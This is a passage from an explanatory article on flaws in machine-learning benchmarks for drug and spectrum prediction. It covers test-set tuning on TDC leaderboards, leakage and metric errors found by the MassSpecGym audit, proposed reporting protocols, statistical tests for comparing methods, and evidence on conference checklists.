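
Koleiev and colleagues also measured how far a developer could rise on the leaderboard by tuning on TDC's public test labels. They built models with LightGBM, a tree-based method like XGBoost, and searched twice for the best molecular features and hyperparameters for each task. The legitimate search scored each choice by cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the training data in turn, while the other used the test set.

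Models not tuned on the test set reached the top three on two of the 22 leaderboards. Tuning on the test set raised this to ten, including five first places, and improved the median rank from ninth to fifth. The table shows some of the largest changes and two tasks where test-set tuning did not help.

| Task | Measure | Honest score (rank) | Test-tuned score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury | AUC | 0.860 (16) | 0.942 (2) |
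| Breakdown by liver microsomes | Rank correlation | 0.554 (14) | 0.631 (1) |
| Mutations in bacteria | AUC | 0.842 (10) | 0.872 (1) |
| Passage through gut cells | Average error | 0.288 (7) | 0.269 (2) |
| Bioavailability | AUC | 0.674 (21) | 0.715 (21) |
| Spread through body tissues | Rank correlation | 0.495 (11) | 0.491 (13) |

On the eight tasks scored by AUC, the average gain was 0.033, close to the 0.040 that Roth found for picking the best of ten models by test score. A gain of this size moves a model up many places because the top scores are close together. On gut permeability, the test-tuned model's error of 0.269 was lower than the 0.271 that the auditors got from CaliciBoost, the official leader. The test-tuned model came second only because the leaderboard still listed CaliciBoost's published error of 0.256.

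The honest search still used test results in two ways. It produced up to three versions of each model, and the reported rank is that of the version that did best on the leaderboard. The auditors also skipped hyperparameter tuning on tasks where a model already ranked first, so they used a test result to decide when to stop. Both choices favour the honest models, so the true effect of test-set tuning may be larger. Several of the auditors work for Receptor.AI, a drug-discovery company, and they present these models as an example of proper development, which is a reason to treat the models' ranks with some caution.

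MapLight ranked in the top three on 17 leaderboards and MapLight + GNN on 15, while LightGBM models deliberately tuned on the test sets did so on ten. Koleiev and colleagues conclude that the leading models are probably better designed. MapLight uses the same features for every task, which supports this conclusion because its developers did not fit the features to each test set. But the developers have not explained how they chose those features, and tuning a better method than LightGBM on the test sets might have achieved more.

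### Twenty-six papers on one benchmark

A leaderboard can also mislead when every program runs but the papers measure different things. The latest version of *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, an audit first released in June 2026, reports evaluation problems in at least 18 of 26 papers, up from 17 previously. In one MassSpecGym task, a model receives the mass spectrum of an unknown molecule and must pick the molecule from a list of candidates. In another, it must generate the molecule's structure.

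The papers differed first in what they kept out of training. MassSpecGym's official split keeps test molecules structurally distant from training molecules. Many developers also train on millions of molecules from elsewhere, and they usually remove only exact matches to the test set. The auditors trained one generator with several different filters. With 2.5 million extra molecules, it produced the right structure 7.95% of the time when they removed only exact matches and 6.41% when they also removed closely related molecules. With 50 million, the figures were 9.50% and 8.99%. Two papers could therefore both report excluding the test molecules and still differ by more than a percentage point because of the filter alone.

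Simulated data caused larger differences. The generator FRIGID had a reported accuracy of 18.29% using a component trained on simulated spectra. The component's developers had chosen molecules to simulate because they resembled the test molecules. With a replacement component, FRIGID's accuracy was 9.05%. The first figure covers only 17,082 test spectra and the second covers all 17,556, but the missing 3% could explain very little of the drop.

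In the candidate lists, the correct molecules came from laboratory databases and the wrong ones from PubChem, a very large public database, and the two sources used different styles of SMILES string. A classifier given only the strings, not the spectra, picked the right molecule 99.66% of the time. When the auditors rewrote all the strings in one style, its accuracy fell to 8.20%. The accuracy of a system that did use the spectra fell from 82.4% to 6.7%, so it too had mostly learned to tell the styles apart.

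One shortcut remains because correct molecules tend to be common, well-studied compounds, which PubChem lists early. Choosing the first candidate in PubChem's default order is right 49.98% of the time, while the best valid method on the corrected leaderboard is right 40.31% of the time. The auditors advise developers to replace every spectrum with the same constant values and check that accuracy falls.

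Metrics with the same name also gave very different results. The auditors scored one set of FRIGID's predictions in several ways:

| Measure | Standard setting | Alternative setting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 9.05%, ignoring arrangement in space | 4.97%, requiring the right arrangement |
| Fingerprint similarity (higher is better) | 0.387 | 0.319 to 0.397 |
| Structural distance (lower is better) | 12.60 | 37.99 |

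The last difference comes mostly from a setting that controls when the software switches from exact distances to an approximation. The leaderboard lists randomly generated molecules at a distance of 21.11, so the wrong setting would make FRIGID look worse than random generation.

An error in one program can affect many models that reuse it. Several generators reused MIST, a network that converts spectra into a description of the molecule. When MIST processes several spectra together, it pads the shorter ones with blank entries, and a coding error let those blanks affect the result. With one faulty copy of MIST, a generator was right 31.75% of the time when it processed 24 spectra together and 10.73% when it processed them one at a time. With a newly trained copy, it was right 3.29% of the time. The auditors could not reproduce the faulty copy from its published training recipe.

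The corrections greatly lowered some scores but did not substantially change the ranking of methods on the generation task. The auditors include developers of MIST and of two other methods at the top of the corrected candidate leaderboard, so they too were ranking their own work.

### What to report

Publishing the following eight items would have revealed most of these failures or made them easier to find.

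| Publish | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|
| Dataset version, checksum, and the examples in each part of the split | Changed data; an accidental new split |
| Selection rule: what the developers chose, by which score, on which data | Test-set tuning |
| Tuning budget for every method, including baselines | A poorly tuned baseline |
| Scores of all seeds and all submitted versions | A lucky run |
| Metric code and settings, and the number of examples scored | Different measures with the same name; skipped examples |
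| An interval for each score, and each model's answer to every test example | A lead due to chance |
| Code, trained model and exact package versions | Results that nobody can rerun |
| Known overlap with training data, and the method of finding it | Test molecules in another form |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. If TDC had published checksums and entrants had quoted them, the auditors could have told at once whether the bioavailability data had changed. Released split files are just as useful, because others can check them for overlap between training and test data. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* examined the released files of a study in which Khoo and Barzilay had made their own random split, and found that 95.3% of the test spectra came from molecules that were also in the training set.

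The same study shows why papers should report how many examples they scored. It reported that looking up the most similar known spectrum beat machine learning, but according to the audit, the look-up program skipped every test spectrum without a training molecule of the same chemical formula. On another of the study's splits, it skipped 9,471 of 16,042 spectra, so its test was easier than the machine-learning model's. The auditors could trace this only because they had kept the original code before an update replaced the repository's history. Authors should therefore archive the version of the code that produced their results, as well as linking to the repository.

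A paper can state its selection rule in a few sentences. *ToxLens* (Strømme, de Sá and Ascher, 2026) describes a toxicity model retrained on fixed TDC splits. The researchers left the test set unchanged and took a tenth of the remaining data for validation. In their main experiment, they trained with seeds 42 to 46, kept the checkpoint with the best validation score for each seed, and averaged the five models' predictions. They also used validation data to set the cutoffs between toxic and non-toxic. By this description, the test set played no part in these choices, though a reader would need to check the code to confirm it.

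Averaging five models usually raises accuracy, so papers should also state whether a score comes from one model or several combined. TDC's leaderboards do not show this, as the chemistry blog Blopig points out. The most informative way to report the tuning budget is an expected-best-score curve, which shows how well each method does at every budget up to the one its developers used.

Even with fixed code, a rerun often can't be expected to match the published score exactly. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that results changed with the graphics processor and the version of PyTorch. One of their five tasks never became perfectly repeatable, even with every seed fixed. A rerun therefore needs a stated tolerance. Under MassSpecGym's new rules, a difference of more than 0.5 percentage points from the published score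 calls for an explanation.

Authors need to describe how they checked for overlap between training and test data, because "we removed the test molecules" can mean very different things. MassSpecGym's auditors recommend comparing only the part of a molecule's identifier that describes how its atoms are connected, a check that would have caught danazol. They also suggest reporting accuracy separately for test molecules with and without close relatives in the training data.

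### Testing whether one method beats another

Complete reporting still leaves readers to decide whether a difference matters. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that method A would outperform method B if someone trained both again:

1. Draw a random split of the data and new seeds, then train and test both methods.
2. Repeat this many times and calculate the share of runs that A wins.
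3. Draw random samples from these pairs of results, with replacement, and recalculate the share for each sample. The middle 95% of the shares forms an interval.
4. Conclude that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

The first condition in step 4 rules out chance as the explanation, and the second rules out improvements too small to matter. The table applies the test to three made-up comparisons.

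| Runs | Won by A | Share | Approximate interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.74 | Could be chance |
| 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.83 | A is better |
| 500 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.64 | Real, but too small to matter |

In the second row, A passes although it won fewer than 75% of the runs, because the rule requires only that a winning probability of 0.75 is plausible. Papers should therefore report the interval as well as whether the method passed. If the two methods' scores are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, a winning probability of 0.75 corresponds to an average lead of about 0.24 points. Bouthillier and colleagues chose 0.75 because it worked well on their five tasks, and they leave the final value to each research community.

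Bouthillier and colleagues tested the rule in simulations based on those tasks. Comparing single runs produced a winner between equally good methods about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. The rule, with 50 runs, reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%. Comparing the averages of 50 runs missed about 90% of meaningful improvements, partly because the simulation required a lead of about two standard deviations, the average size of a published improvement. They acknowledge that this threshold was the main problem and that a t-test, which adapts its threshold to the noise, would avoid it.

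What varies between runs matters as much as how many there are. The choice of data caused the most variation in scores, while the random initial weights generally caused less than half as much. If researchers tune the hyperparameters once and reuse them, all the runs share whatever luck was in that tuning. When k scores have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

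k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent scores. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 runs are worth about nine. Varying the data, the order of training examples and the initial weights together lowers the correlation, so it makes the average more precise even though single scores vary more.

Researchers can apply the test only to methods they can retrain. With a finished model behind a company's interface or a file of competition predictions, only the choice of test examples can vary. The right tool in those cases is the paired comparison of answers to the same questions, which is why the protocol includes reporting every answer.

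OpenADMET's May 2026 guide to comparing entries in its blind challenges, *Peak Performance or Just Noise?*, warns that the margins between top entries are often smaller than the noise in the data. It also warns that ordinary bootstrap methods, which draw repeated samples from the test set, can make chance differences look significant. For example, a test that treats 1,000 such samples as 1,000 independent results will find almost any gap significant. One of the guide's alternatives is a permutation test, in which an analyst swaps two models' predictions on a random half of the compounds, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. If gaps as large as the real one are common, the lead could easily be due to chance.

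Neither approach fully solves the problem of many entrants. With 25 models there are 300 pairs, so at the 5% level about 15 pairs would appear to differ even if all the models were equally good. Stricter thresholds reduce these false findings but make real improvements harder to detect. Bouthillier and colleagues accept that the choice of winner among hundreds of contestants is partly arbitrary. On TDC, Koleiev and colleagues cite a statistical comparison that could not distinguish many of the top entries. *Benchmarking ML in ADMET predictions* (2024), the preprint reporting that comparison, proposes combining cross-validation with hypothesis tests.

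### Checklists and submission rules

Conferences and journals have tried to improve reporting with checklists. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to answer each question on its checklist with yes, no or not applicable and to justify the answer in a sentence or two. According to the instructions reproduced in *Lost in the Request* (2026), the conference will reject any paper without the checklist before review. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with the paper.

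The NeurIPS checklist covers data splits, training details, error bars and computing resources, but omits several items in the protocol above. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) listed 22 common concerns about evaluation and found that the NeurIPS checklist addressed six and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) checklist eight. The ACL checklist also discourages tuning on held-out data and asks authors which implementation and settings they used for each metric. Answering that question would have exposed MassSpecGym's metric problem.

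Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive so far but objects that someone who invented their results could fill it in as easily as the NeurIPS checklist. Honest error is a more common problem. The developer of GradientBoost and XGBoost could have truthfully answered that they had used a validation set for tuning, without knowing what the function call had put in it.

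Leaderboards can check more than conferences do, because they receive results in a standard form. TDC has no systematic check of whether entrants' code is available or works. MassSpecGym's version 1.5 is much stricter:

- Entrants submit their scores with 99.9% confidence intervals and a form describing the code, training data and filters.
- A program looks for the faults that the audit found, including the padding error and overlap with the test set. Serious faults block the entry unless the organisers document a reason to override them.
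- The organisers decide on lesser warnings and compare the form with the paper.
- Entrants who used extra training data must publish it for checking, or run the overlap check themselves and share the output.

These rules still have gaps. The organisers accept entries that removed only exact matches to test molecules, and they do not automatically reject an entry because its trained model is missing or irreproducible. A language model does part of the automatic review, and the audit shows two of its reports but does not measure how often it misses a fault or raises a false alarm. Koleiev and colleagues want TDC to require entrants to submit working models in a standard environment, to be scored on a hidden test set.

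### Do checklists change what researchers do?

*From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) reports that over 75% of submissions in a NeurIPS programme included materials for reproducing the results when a checklist asked for them. Reviewers rated papers with higher checklist scores as more reproducible, and those papers were more likely to be accepted. These correlations do not show that the checklist improved anything, because careful researchers may both fill in checklists well and write better papers.

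*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) tracked seven kinds of documentation in papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024, and compared the yearly rate of improvement before and after each conference introduced a checklist. Documentation was already improving before the checklists, and the rate did not systematically increase afterward (p = 0.84). The reported effect size implies that improvement sped up in only about 42% of the comparisons. This is good evidence against a large, lasting acceleration. However, comparing rates could miss a one-time jump in the year a conference introduced its checklist, and nobody knows whether the earlier trend would have continued without checklists.

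Checklists may also give authors a reason to answer "yes" when it isn't true, if reviewers prefer that answer. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) describes an earlier study of 10,405 submissions to language-processing conferences, in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Some authors gave the same answer to every question.

Most of this research measures what papers report. *From Guidelines to Practice* notes that few studies test whether better documentation helps anyone reproduce a result. The TDC audit suggests a large difference between what papers provide and what others can reproduce, since nine of the ten models had public code but only six of those nine passed the first check.

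### What the protocol costs

Repeated training takes the most computing time. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours to estimate one method's performance from 100 runs with fresh tuning for every run. Tuning once and varying everything else took 21 hours. Depending on the task, this faster estimate was as precise as one from 2 to 100 fully independent runs. Varying only the initial weights, as many researchers do, also took 21 hours, but the estimate was never more precise than one from about two independent runs.

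A company that can afford to train its largest model only once cannot run a test that requires repeated training runs. It can still publish most of the protocol, including the data version, selection rule, tuning budget, metric settings and answers to each question, because these need no extra training. It can also use the existing answers to calculate a confidence interval that accounts for the choice of test questions. Without repeated runs, however, the comparison applies only to the finished models and cannot show which training method is better.

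Other items mostly take people's time. Authors have to record package versions while they work, then test the installation on a clean computer. That test would have exposed the faults in ADMETrix, SimGCN and ZairaChem. Keeping a full record of tuning is harder, because researchers drop many ideas after a quick look at the results and never count them as trials. Companies may be unwilling to release code or training data.

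Organisers who rerun entries take on some of the work themselves, and repeating all the training, as AlgoPerf's organisers did, takes a lot of it. Rerunning only the finished models takes far less and would catch dead links, broken installations and inconsistent metrics. It would not have caught the function call in GradientBoost and XGBoost, which affected only the tuning and had to be found by reading the code.
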